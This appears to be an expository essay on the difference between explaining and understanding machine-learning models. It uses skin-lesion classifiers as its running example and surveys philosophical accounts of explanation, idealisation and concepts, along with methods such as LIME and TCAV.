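# Understanding versus explanation in machine learning

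## What it means to ask whether someone understands a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best-known models are neural networks, and the people who build them often cannot say how a particular network arrives at its results. Many researchers try to solve this problem by producing explanations. Some explanations use concepts ("this unit responds to stripes"), and others use pictures, such as heat maps laid over a photograph, synthetic images or diagrams.

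An explanation is a statement, picture or simpler model that somebody offers to show why or how something happens. It can exist even if nobody grasps it. Understanding is the state or ability of someone (or possibly something) that grasps how the parts of a thing depend on one another, though philosophers disagree about what grasping is.

### Four relations

A skin-lesion classifier takes a photograph of a mole and outputs a number. If the number is above a threshold, the program flags the mole as possibly malignant. Esteva and colleagues published a famous classifier of this kind in 2017. According to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, it identified malignant lesions as well as 21 board-certified dermatologists did. *DermKG* (2026) reports that such networks match dermatologists' accuracy on selected tasks, but that their decisions are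 hard to audit and they perform worse on under-represented diseases and skin tones.

The verb "understand" can join a person, this classifier and the disease in four ways:

- A person understands the model: she grasps how the network turns photographs into scores.
- A person understands why the model gave one output: she grasps why this mole got a high score.
- A person understands the disease through the model: she learns something about melanoma from what the network picks up.
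- The model understands what it outputs: the network itself grasps what it is for a lesion to be malignant.

What follows is mainly about whether people understand models, whether models understand their outputs, and how easily people go from a yes on the first question to a yes on the second.

Scientists often use a model to understand the thing it models, such as a disease, which is different from understanding the model itself. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can do this without knowing the network's inner details. They need evidence that ties the model to the world, and she calls the lack of it "link uncertainty". Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to melanoma, so they can learn something from a lesion classifier even if it is opaque. She contrasts it with an equally opaque network that guesses sexual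 orientation from dating-site photographs, where the supporting science is missing and the network explains nothing about its subject.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a model is reliable and an explanation of it is faithful, it does not follow that the disease works the way the model does. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the model's output. Checking reliability compares predictions with outcomes, and checking faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither check examines the structure of the disease.

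In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five lesion classifiers. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs and recorded how the scores changed. A pinker tint moved the scores of DeepDerm, a reproduction of the 2017 classifier, towards "benign", and those of a smartphone app called Scanoma towards "malignant". These are solid findings about the two programs, but they teach a doctor nothing about melanoma. The team suspects that the programs respond to tint because of accidents in how people took or processed the training images.

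People usually begin to attribute understanding to the machine itself through harmless shorthand. In the same audit, dermatologists described what the classifiers respond to in their own terms: atypical pigment networks, number of colours and blue-white veil. "The classifier uses atypical pigment networks" then means that a score depends on a property of the photograph. Readers can easily infer that the classifier also has the dermatologist's idea of a pigment network and some sense of why it matters, but the audit provides no evidence either way. Closer agreement with doctors did not even mean greater accuracy. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on which of two images looked more malignant, although other classifiers predicted better.

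Whether a network ever understands its outputs is nonetheless a real question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses it by examining the internal workings of language models. Researchers can measure and manipulate every internal operation of these models, but they share no overarching framework for interpreting what they find.

### What a trained network is

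A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The photograph enters as a list of numbers that record the colour and brightness of its pixels. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function:

$$a = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

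Here the $x$ are the inputs, the $w$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $g$ is the fixed function. The result $a$ is the unit's activation for that photograph and an input to the next layer. A common choice of $g$ leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Suppose a unit takes the darkness of two neighbouring pixels as input, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of −0.5. If the left pixel is dark (0.9) and the right one is light (0.2), the total is 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.5, and the activation is 0.7. If both pixels are dark, or both are light, the total is negative and the activation is 0. So the unit detects one kind of edge, such as the right-hand rim of a mole, although nothing in it is labelled "edge". As Sullivan describes a standard image classifier, early layers detect lines and edges in roughly this way, later layers detect more abstract arrangements, and the last layer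 outputs the classification.

The designers choose the number of layers, the number of units and the function $g$, but not the weights, which usually start as random numbers. A training program runs a labelled photograph through the network and compares the score with the label. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with many photographs, and then the designers test the network on images not used in training. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* reports that the team behind the 2017 classifier took a network already trained on 1.28 million pictures of generic objects and trained it further on 129,450 pictures of skin lesions. Nobody wrote a rule about ragged borders, so any criteria the network has are in its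 weights.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that someone can read every weight and compute every activation in a network and still have something left to understand. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course. The trained network's millions of weights describe it completely, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

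Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to understand because the description of what they do is too long and can't be shortened enough. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would still improve play. Object recognition seems to resemble Go. Researchers have compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but not readily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions are no easier for people to read. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to facts about the world that don't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns carry them, and a system that deals with balloons has to store such facts one by one. The same is presumably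 true of the many ways a harmless mole can look.

I̶t̶ is worth being careful about how much the argument establishes.

Even if no short description could do a trained network's job, one might still tell a person something true about how the network does it. Lillicrap and Kording allow that such lossy descriptions can be useful for prediction. They hold that understanding has required compactness so far, but they don't claim to prove that it must. They also leave room for an "intermediate language" in which people could one day describe trained networks, though researchers have not yet agreed on one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people still often call the field searching for such a language "pre-paradigmatic".

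Someone who has a network's weights but doesn't know how it was trained can run it on its one task and do little else with it, while someone who knows the learning rule can build variants for other tasks. Neuroscientists had met the same puzzle earlier. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks whose every connection, learning rule and training example is on record, and still asks what a statement of understanding about them would look like.

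### Terms for looking inside

A feature is a property of the input, such as dark pigment inside the lesion, that a unit or a direction in the space of activations responds to. If a layer has 1,000 units, each photograph yields 1,000 activations, which together mark a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Moving in one direction raises some activations and lowers others in fixed proportions. Researchers turned to directions because single units often don't match any single property. Williams and colleagues complain that writers also use "feature" for the unit or direction itself, which confuses properties of the photograph with parts of the model.

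A feature's name can also mislead. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives verbal labels to the features a lesion classifier responds to and maps where in the image each label applies. For most of the lesion types shown, the labels apply to the rim and the surrounding skin but not to the interior, which a dermatologist weighs most. For example, the map for "irregular shape" forms a ring around a mole.

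A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used a related tool, the concept activation vector, which is the direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, show how to find such a direction in models that take images and answer in text. A separate program scores hundreds of images for how strongly a concept is present in each. A linear regression then predicts those scores from the activations, and its coefficients give the direction.

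A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the output depends on it. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which means changing the activations to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. With the lesion classifier, one would shift the activations along the "dark pigment" direction and check whether the malignancy score rises. (The pink tint was a related test, but it altered the photograph and did not show which internal parts respond.) Janizek and colleagues calculate the effect of a very small shift, and they checked their method on models they had trained on coloured shapes, where they could measure the true dependence. When a misleading feature correlated one way with the label in training and the opposite way in the test images, their method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared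 with 18% for a method that used only correlations between images and outputs. Their method failed on features of position, such as left versus right.

An interpretable model is designed so that people can read how it reaches its outputs. A concept bottleneck model for lesions first scores the photograph for named concepts, such as "irregular border" or "several colours", and then computes the diagnosis from those scores. *DermKG* shows that this readability limits what the model can diagnose, because no such model can distinguish two diseases that share the same description in the chosen concepts, however well it recognises those concepts.

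Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to explain a model that was not designed to be interpretable. *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) overlays heat maps on skin photographs to mark the regions that most influenced a classifier with 85.61% accuracy. A heat map shows which regions mattered but not what about them mattered. DeGrave and colleagues therefore preferred counterfactual images. They trained a second network to alter a photograph slightly until the classifier changed its prediction, and dermatologists then recorded the differences between the "benign" and "malignant" versions.

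Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find the steps by which a trained network computes its output. For the lesion classifier, researchers would have to show which units detect edges, how later units combine those edges into something like an irregular border, and how that result raises the score. They would also need interventions to support each step.

### One output and the whole model

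Philosophers distinguish understanding-why, which concerns a particular event, from objectual understanding, which concerns a whole subject or system. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies the distinction to machine learning and collects several definitions of objectual understanding. Linda Zagzebski defines it as grasping the relations of parts to other parts and perhaps to the whole, and John Greco as knowing "a system of dependence relations". In a first classification, also found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), an explanation of a single prediction gives understanding-why, and objectual understanding comes from a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the original model across many inputs.

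Páez thinks understanding-why and objectual understanding are less separate than this suggests. Someone who has merely heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but cannot say what would happen if human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. To answer such questions, she needs some grasp of the atmosphere as a system. Páez concludes, following Stephen Grimm, that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale, and that nobody understands a model's decision without some understanding of the model.

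One of the failures in the lesion audit supports his view. A classifier called ModelDerm labelled a melanoma benign, and the counterfactual images suggested that it had treated dark pigment as a sign of a benign lesion, the reverse of what a dermatologist would expect. This partly explains the output. The error makes more sense once one knows something about the model as a whole, namely that its training included no dermoscopic images (pictures taken through a magnifying skin instrument), the kind it had received here.

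Páez goes further and denies that changing inputs and watching outputs is counterfactual reasoning, since it yields only weak generalisations. That seems too strict, because after testing DeepDerm on 20,260 tinted photographs, one can predict with some confidence how a pinker image would change its score, even without a theory of how the model works internally. But he is right that such results give little guidance about untried changes.

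None of this settles what grasping is. The answers in the literature fall roughly into three groups, though this grouping is only for convenience and is not an established classification. The first treats understanding as conceptual expression, the ability to put a thing into concepts and reason with them. A doctor understands the classifier in this sense if she can state what its scores depend on and draw conclusions from that. The second treats understanding as imaginative modelling, which means forming a mental model of the thing and running it. The doctor pictures a paler mole and follows the change through to the score. The third treats understanding as personal meaning, which means grasping what the thing means for one's own life, aims or situation. A patient understands in this sense when he takes in what the flag on his own mole may mean for him.

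## How explanation and understanding come apart

A doctor can have a correct explanation of a classifier's output and still understand nothing, and she may also understand something that nobody has explained to her. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science said little about either possibility because they saw explanation as their subject and left understanding to psychologists.

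Their starting point was a theory that Carl Hempel set out with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. To explain an event, on this theory, is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. Philosophers call the scheme deductive-nomological ("nomological" means "involving laws"), and Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, writes it like this:

$$\begin{array}{l} L_1, L_2, \dots, L_n \\ C_1, C_2, \dots, C_n \\ \hline E \end{array}$$

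The $L$ are general laws, the $C$ describe particular conditions, and $E$ describes the event. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. The law is that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, the condition is that somebody has brought a magnet close, and the conclusion is that the bearing moves. The deduction must be valid and need at least one of the laws, and every statement in it must be true. Philosophers call this truth requirement "factivity". Understanding is likewise factive if it requires that what one takes to be true is in fact true.

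Nothing in the scheme refers to a person, so an argument on a sheet of paper in a locked drawer would count as an explanation. Hempel accepted this. As Páez recounts, Hempel and later Wesley Salmon regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation, which a philosophical theory could ignore. (A German tradition also separates explaining from understanding, but in a sense that has to do with meaning.)

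### Explanation without understanding

Hempel's attitude is a problem because understanding doesn't reliably follow from explanation. A student can memorize a proof and recite it perfectly without knowing why any line follows from the one before. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, gives a scientific example. Suppose Newton's theory of gravity is exactly right. Someone knows Newton's laws, and a reliable source has told her that, given certain background conditions, they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. So she knows all the premises and knows that the deduction exists, but she can't see how it goes. Strevens concludes that she doesn't understand Kepler's laws.

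In Salmon's best-known counterexample to Hempel, a man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. One can deduce this from the premises that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant and that this man takes them. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills made no difference. Similarly, one can deduce that a hexed sample of salt will dissolve in water from the fact that all hexed salt does, even though the hex is irrelevant.

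The pill argument is perhaps better evidence against Hempel's scheme than against the link between explanation and understanding, since one can deny that the argument explains anything. One can't deny this of the memorised proof, because the proof is perfectly good and any shortcoming is the student's.

Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, disputes even this case. He says understanding comes in degrees, so students who learn explanations by rote have a little of it and would gain more with further knowledge. This sounds right for a student who can say only that carbon dioxide warms the earth, but odd for the reciter of the proof, who already knows every line. But Khalifa thinks explanations also provide knowledge of how the steps support one another. If the reciter lacks that knowledge, Khalifa and Strevens disagree mostly about what to call her condition.

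### Understanding without explanation

Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that understanding is possible without explanation. He identified understanding with the benefits of a good explanation, which he took to be knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility and what unifies different phenomena. He then looked for other ways to get each benefit.

Lipton illustrates the understanding of causes with the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky when seen from the earth. A person who plays with an orrery can see how this happens but may be unable to put it into words. Lipton illustrates the understanding of necessity with Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Suppose heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair weighs more than either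 stone and should fall faster than both. The contradiction shows that speed of fall can't depend on weight in this way, but it doesn't explain why nature is like that.

The argument that understanding can come from learning what was possible relies on false explanations. In Khalifa's example, a firm hires a man called Jones for his long experience. His other credentials are unremarkable, and seeing that none of them explains his hiring shows how easily he might have missed the job. Finally, analogies can unify different phenomena, as when Darwin compared natural selection to animal breeding.

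Strevens replies that the person with the orrery does have an explanation. She grasps it but can't state it, though someone else could state it for her. That may be so, but if people can have explanations they can't express, it is hard to imagine any case that would count against his claim that there is no understanding without explanation.

Khalifa concedes more. He accepts Lipton's cases but argues that explanation is still the ideal by which we measure them. Whenever someone understands something without an explanation, he claims, a correct and reasonably good explanation would provide that understanding and more. He also points out that Lipton's other routes to understanding often fail to produce it. For example, the argument "Either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist; unicorns do not exist; therefore parity is conserved" is sound but does not improve anyone's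 understanding of nuclear physics.

Neither reply refutes Lipton's modest point, which matters for machine learning because much of what researchers offer is a picture or a control to adjust. Someone who has altered hundreds of photographs and watched how the malignancy score changed may have learned something about the classifier that she could not write down. On Khalifa's view, she would still learn more from a good statement of how the classifier works, if someone could produce one.

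### Skill or truth

Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, adds a skill to the explanation. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. Take the theory that a gas consists of molecules in rapid motion. Heat the gas in a sealed container, and anyone at home with the theory can tell that the molecules will hit the walls harder and that the pressure will rise. She needs no numbers. (It may help her to visualise the molecules, but de Regt doesn't require it.)

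De Regt and Dieks (2005) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that intelligibility depends on who the scientists are and when they live. Seventeenth-century physicists found a theory of mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted by contact. After Newton's success, eighteenth-century physicists took action at a distance as their model of intelligibility.

The criterion defines fairly precisely what Lillicrap and Kording find missing from a trained network. Someone who has all the weights of a lesion classifier must still calculate the score to tell whether a slightly pinker mole would get a higher one, so the weights are not an intelligible theory for her.

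De Regt does not side with Lipton, though. As Erasmus and colleagues quote him, a phenomenon is understood only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is free of contradiction. He disagrees with Strevens and Khalifa about whether understanding requires truth. De Regt (2015) holds that it does not, because understanding is a skill, and that the crucial condition is intelligibility. Strevens defines scientific understanding as grasping a correct explanation, and Khalifa's standard is knowing an explanation that is at least approximately true.

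Strevens gives the example of creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. Even if their story invokes proper causal laws and they have mastered every part of it, they still don't understand how the canyon formed. This seems right, but de Regt can agree, because the flood story doesn't fit the evidence. Khalifa's example of a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient is harder for de Regt to accommodate. Her diagnosis may be reasonable and fit every symptom she has seen so far. It is still natural to say that she misunderstands why the patient is ill, and only the falsehood of her diagnosis explains why she does.

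### Do neural networks already have explanations?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that a complicated explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. If an event follows from a law, it also follows from any longer list of laws that together entail that law, and the deduction is just as valid. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation. Engineers often say that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate, but Erasmus and colleagues think this confuses explanation with understanding.

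Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that sorts breast tissue into four categories by density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained and tested the 18-layer network on 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% in a clinic. To explain why the network classified one image as dense, Erasmus and colleagues treat its weights and connections, and the rule of choosing the most probable category, as Hempel's laws. The numbers that encode the image are the conditions, and the classification follows by arithmetic.

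They also apply three other accounts of explanation to the network. A statistical explanation would derive the network's accuracy from facts about its training. A causal one would trace signals from node to node, and a mechanistic one would describe the parts and what each does. So the user of a complex network has explanations available but lacks understanding. The remedy is what they call interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

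Páez rejects all four. His most interesting objection is about laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and he didn't count a statement that merely lists facts about particular things. Páez says a list of weights is exactly that kind of statement. But earlier in the same chapter, he calls trained models "akin to a law of nature" because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Both descriptions are partly right, since the function applies to every possible input image but belongs to a single artefact. Hempel was thinking about nature, and his requirement doesn't clearly settle how to classify something people have built.

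He is more convincing on the statistical version. If developers deployed a network because it had passed its tests, saying that its outputs are probably right because it is reliable adds nothing. He argues against the causal and mechanistic versions on the grounds that the network is a piece of mathematics, in which "signals" pass between nodes only by analogy. He accepts that there are real causes inside the computer that runs it, but argues that nobody could match them to the mathematical steps.

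Páez also seems mistaken in claiming that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers (those between input and output) because many different settings would produce equally accurate models. That is a problem for someone who has only the training data and wants to infer the weights, but anyone with the model file can read them directly. Outsiders often can't do so because a company keeps the file secret.

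Erasmus and colleagues make a fair case that a full deduction of a network's output exists and is true. The two sides are closer on how useful it is than their language suggests, since both accept that a printout of the weights would not help the doctor understand the network. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI". He thinks a person shows understanding of a system by using it successfully. She understands it to the extent that she can say what would happen if things were different, or can repair, improve or exploit the system. He welcomes any method that helps her do this, including one that gives her a simpler model that is strictly false.

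### The rationalisation objection

That last concession worries many critics, because the simpler model behind a post-hoc explanation usually works differently from the network. In outline, LIME, a widely used method, would explain the classification of a mole photograph by making many copies with different patches greyed out, running each copy through the classifier and recording the scores. It then fits a simple formula in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the score, giving the most weight to the copies that differ least from the original. The patches with the largest amounts become the explanation.

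Babic and colleagues objected in 2021 that post-hoc explanation methods supply rationalisations, like the reasons a person invents after acting, and leave users with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, states the objection as an argument. The explaining model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. A model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding of the original, so post-hoc explanations provide none. Fleisher grants the two defects, which are hard to deny because, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out, an explanation that matched the original perfectly could replace it.

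A small example makes it easier to see what is at stake. Let the "network" be the function $x^2$, and suppose that somebody wants to know how it behaves near $x = 3$. There the square is 9 and grows six times as fast as $x$, so the straight line that fits best at that point is

$$9 + 6(x - 3) = 6x - 9.$$

At $x = 3.1$, the square $x^2$ is 9.61 and the line $6x - 9$ gives 9.6, which is close enough for most purposes. At $x = -3$, the square is 9 and the line gives −27. The gap is always $(x-3)^2$, so it is tiny near 3 and grows quickly further out. The line also rises for negative $x$, where the square falls. Between −3 and −2, the square falls from 9 to 4 while the line rises from −27 to −21.

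The critics are right that the line $6x - 9$ works differently from the square function. The function multiplies a number by itself, and nobody could discover that from the line. But the line does show that a small increase in the input near 3 raises the output by about six times that increase, and a person who learns this has learned something true about the function that she can use.

### Fleisher's reply

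Fleisher answers that science is full of explanations like this line. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. It comes with a model in which molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another, but no such molecules exist. A more accurate formula, the van der Waals equation, corrects for the attraction. Yet students who learn the ideal gas law surely understand gases better. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation.

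Fleisher argues that LIME helps users in the same ways that idealisations help scientists. Idealisations make a model simple enough to follow. They can also mark what makes no difference. The ideal gas law sets molecular attraction to zero, and a competent reader can infer that she may ignore it. Idealisations can also isolate one pattern among many. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces without sex. These assumptions are known to be false, but they make it easier to see how bats benefit from sharing in the long run. Similarly, LIME greys out the parts of an image that made little difference, and it ignores large changes to the input so that the effect of small ones is easier to see.

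In one practical example, a classifier seemed able to tell wolves from huskies, but LIME revealed that it was using the snow in the background. LIME's formula worked nothing like the network, yet the developers still learned something important and true from it.

This argument succeeds as a reply to the claim that a differently built model can never provide understanding. But the comparison with the gas law is weaker when it comes to knowing a model's limits. Scientists know the limits of the gas law well, as Fleisher himself notes, and they have a better equation to check it against. A user of LIME typically gets a bar chart or a partly greyed photograph. The method does indicate when it can't find a decent fit, but a decent fit near one photograph doesn't show how far from that photograph the formula stops working.

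The square function shows how little such a report may reveal. If we fit a straight line by least squares to sample points spread evenly on both sides of 3, the slope is 6 whether the points run from 2.9 to 3.1 or from −7 to 13. A user who sees only "importance: 6" can't tell whether the approximation is excellent or poor. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the rule "output the input" explains it exactly. The rule fails below zero, but everyone can see where zero is, so it needn't mislead anyone. But with a photograph of a mole, no one can mark a comparable boundary for where an explanation holds.

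Páez cites Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that a person who doesn't know the limits of a local approximation will at best find it incomprehensible and at worst be misled by it. They added that researchers generally avoided testing such approximations or working out where they hold. Experiments with heat maps, discussed in a later section, give little reason to think that users work out these limits by themselves. Fleisher concedes that different post-hoc methods often identify different features as the most important for the same output, and that successful uses may currently be rare. His argument allows for understanding through a false model, but doesn't show that many people have achieved it.

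### Does understanding have to be true?

Whether a false model can ever be enough for understanding depends on whether understanding is factive, meaning that it requires true beliefs. Duncan Pritchard argues that it is. If I believe that vandals burned down my house when faulty wiring caused the fire, I don't understand why it burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

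Philosophers hold several positions between these cases. Some require only the central beliefs to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the idealisations of science "felicitous falsehoods", which need only be "true enough" for the purpose at hand. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti argue that understanding something as well as possible requires both intelligibility and sufficient truth, so de Regt's skill alone would fall short of the ideal.

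Strevens keeps the demand for truth but applies it to what an idealised model conveys when read properly. Properly read, the gas law means that attraction between molecules makes no difference to whether the law holds approximately, not that there is no attraction, as it appears to mean. Similarly, "All Fs are G" may mean "in certain conditions, all Fs are G". The line $6x - 9$ is then a true description of how the square behaves near 3, even though it is false of the square in general. Páez thinks that anyone who relies on surrogate models has to give up factivity, because such models are always false. On Strevens's reading that doesn't follow, as long as the user remembers that the line describes the square only near 3.

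A homeowner who wrongly blames vandals for the fire will also wrongly conclude that better locks would have saved the house. The engineer's physics is inaccurate too, but the error is far too small to affect any conclusion about the bridge's girders. This is close to Elgin's view that a model may be false in cases we don't care about. But people who rely on an explanation of a medical classifier may not know which cases will matter, because they can't choose the next patient.

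Páez raises a general doubt about this way of judging understanding, because many statements about what would have happened can't be verified. Nobody can burn the house again with better locks, for example. But anyone with access to a classifier can alter the photograph and run it again, so networks are an unusually favourable case for requiring explanations to be true. This checks only the classifier's output, not its inner steps. The statement "darker pigment would have raised this score" may pass every time even though "the classifier adds up pigment and border with these weights" is false. The first statement may be enough for a doctor who wants to know why one mole got a high score, but to understand the classifier as a whole, she would need to replace the second with a true one.

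## Understanding as putting things into concepts

When people describe how a classifier computes its scores, they tend to use concepts they already have, such as "stripes", "irregular border" or "positive sentiment". If understanding something means expressing it in concepts, they are right to do so, and a method that finds concepts inside a network would give them what they need to understand it. Whether any method finds concepts there depends partly on what it takes to have a concept, which philosophers have long disputed.

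### Sorting, inferring and recombining

Philosophers don't agree on what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main candidates: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Cognitive scientists mostly prefer the view that concepts are mental representations. For judging explanations of networks, what a person must be able to do to have a concept matters more than what kind of thing the concept is.

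The least demanding requirement for having a concept is sorting things correctly. Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, objects that even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings, since it rusts in some and not in others. He imagines a wand whose handle lights up when pointed at something "grivey". Its owner finds that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones and dogs are not. She may always apply the word correctly, but she doesn't know what she has learned about a cat when the wand lights up.

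Brandom draws on Wilfrid Sellars, who held that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". Suppose someone has to clear out an attic full of boxes with coloured stickers. At first the stickers are only labels to her. Once she learns that the owner put red stickers on the boxes to throw away, a red sticker describes its box, because she can infer from it that the box should be thrown away.

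Brandom's best-known example is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. He uses it so often that Wanderer's *Parrots* begins an account of his philosophy with it. The parrot may be as reliable as a human observer, but it does not know that red things are coloured or that they can't be green all over. So on Brandom's view, it doesn't have the concept of red. Training it to sort more finely, or by complicated combinations of properties, wouldn't by itself give it the concept.

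In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom identifies the content of a concept with its role in reasoning. Critics find this plausible for words like "and" but less so for words like "bird", whose meaning seems to depend partly on actual birds. One can accept the criticism and still think that someone who can draw no conclusions at all from "that's a bird" lacks the concept. Brandom doesn't mind if people call mere labels concepts, as long as they don't treat those labels as having implications.

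Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that this mole is dark must also be able to think that it is round, or that the sofa is dark, provided she has those concepts. On this view, concepts are parts that a thinker can recombine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of sorting that doesn't meet this requirement. English speakers can hear "r" and "l" as different categories of sound without having a representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thought.

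Clapp and Duhau show in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that Evans did not settle what counts as being able to have a thought, or how many recombinations a thinker must manage. He left open, for example, whether someone who can think "two is prime" must also be able to think "Caesar is prime". If the constraint covers every grammatical combination, ordinary people probably fail it, and if one recombination is enough, it hardly excludes anything. Evans conceded that it might be an ideal that human thought only approximates. *The generality of particular thought* likewise rejects the strong version and defends a weaker one.

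These requirements apply to explanations of networks as well as to parrots. Suppose a researcher labels a unit in an image classifier "stripes". She has the concept of stripes, but labeling the unit may not amount to describing it. If she knows only that the unit activates for striped pictures, she knows when to apply the label but not what follows from it. She would also need to know how the network uses the activation and whether the label still holds when stripes appear in unfamiliar combinations.

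### The argument

The case for concept-based explanations goes roughly like this:

- To understand something is to be able to express it in concepts and reason with them.
- Interpretability methods express a network's internals in concepts.
- So these methods let people understand the network's internals.

One can dispute this definition of understanding. The person with the orrery seemed to understand something she couldn't put into words, and Kant thought that concepts are empty without intuitions, which a later section discusses. But even if the definition is right, the argument holds only if the methods describe what is really in the network. An astrologer also describes a person's character in concepts, but that doesn't make the description accurate. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explainable AI has often had to put interpretability before completeness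 and even realism. Three methods show where the words used to describe a network come from, and therefore how they can be wrong.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. She runs them through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

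Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for a photograph $x$, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a zebra score. The method calculates how fast the score changes as the activations move along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \varepsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive:

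$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the layer has two units, the stripes direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and there are four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
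| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

A small step towards "stripes" raises the zebra score for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the three positive values were a thousand times smaller, because it counts only how many are positive. A meaningless direction can also get a high score by luck, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many sets of random pictures and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from chance.

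They also tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate how much a network relied on each concept. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with the class name printed on the picture, and varied how often the printed name was correct. They then removed the captions to see how well each network did from the picture alone. TCAV scores for the caption and for the picture roughly tracked how much the networks relied on each.

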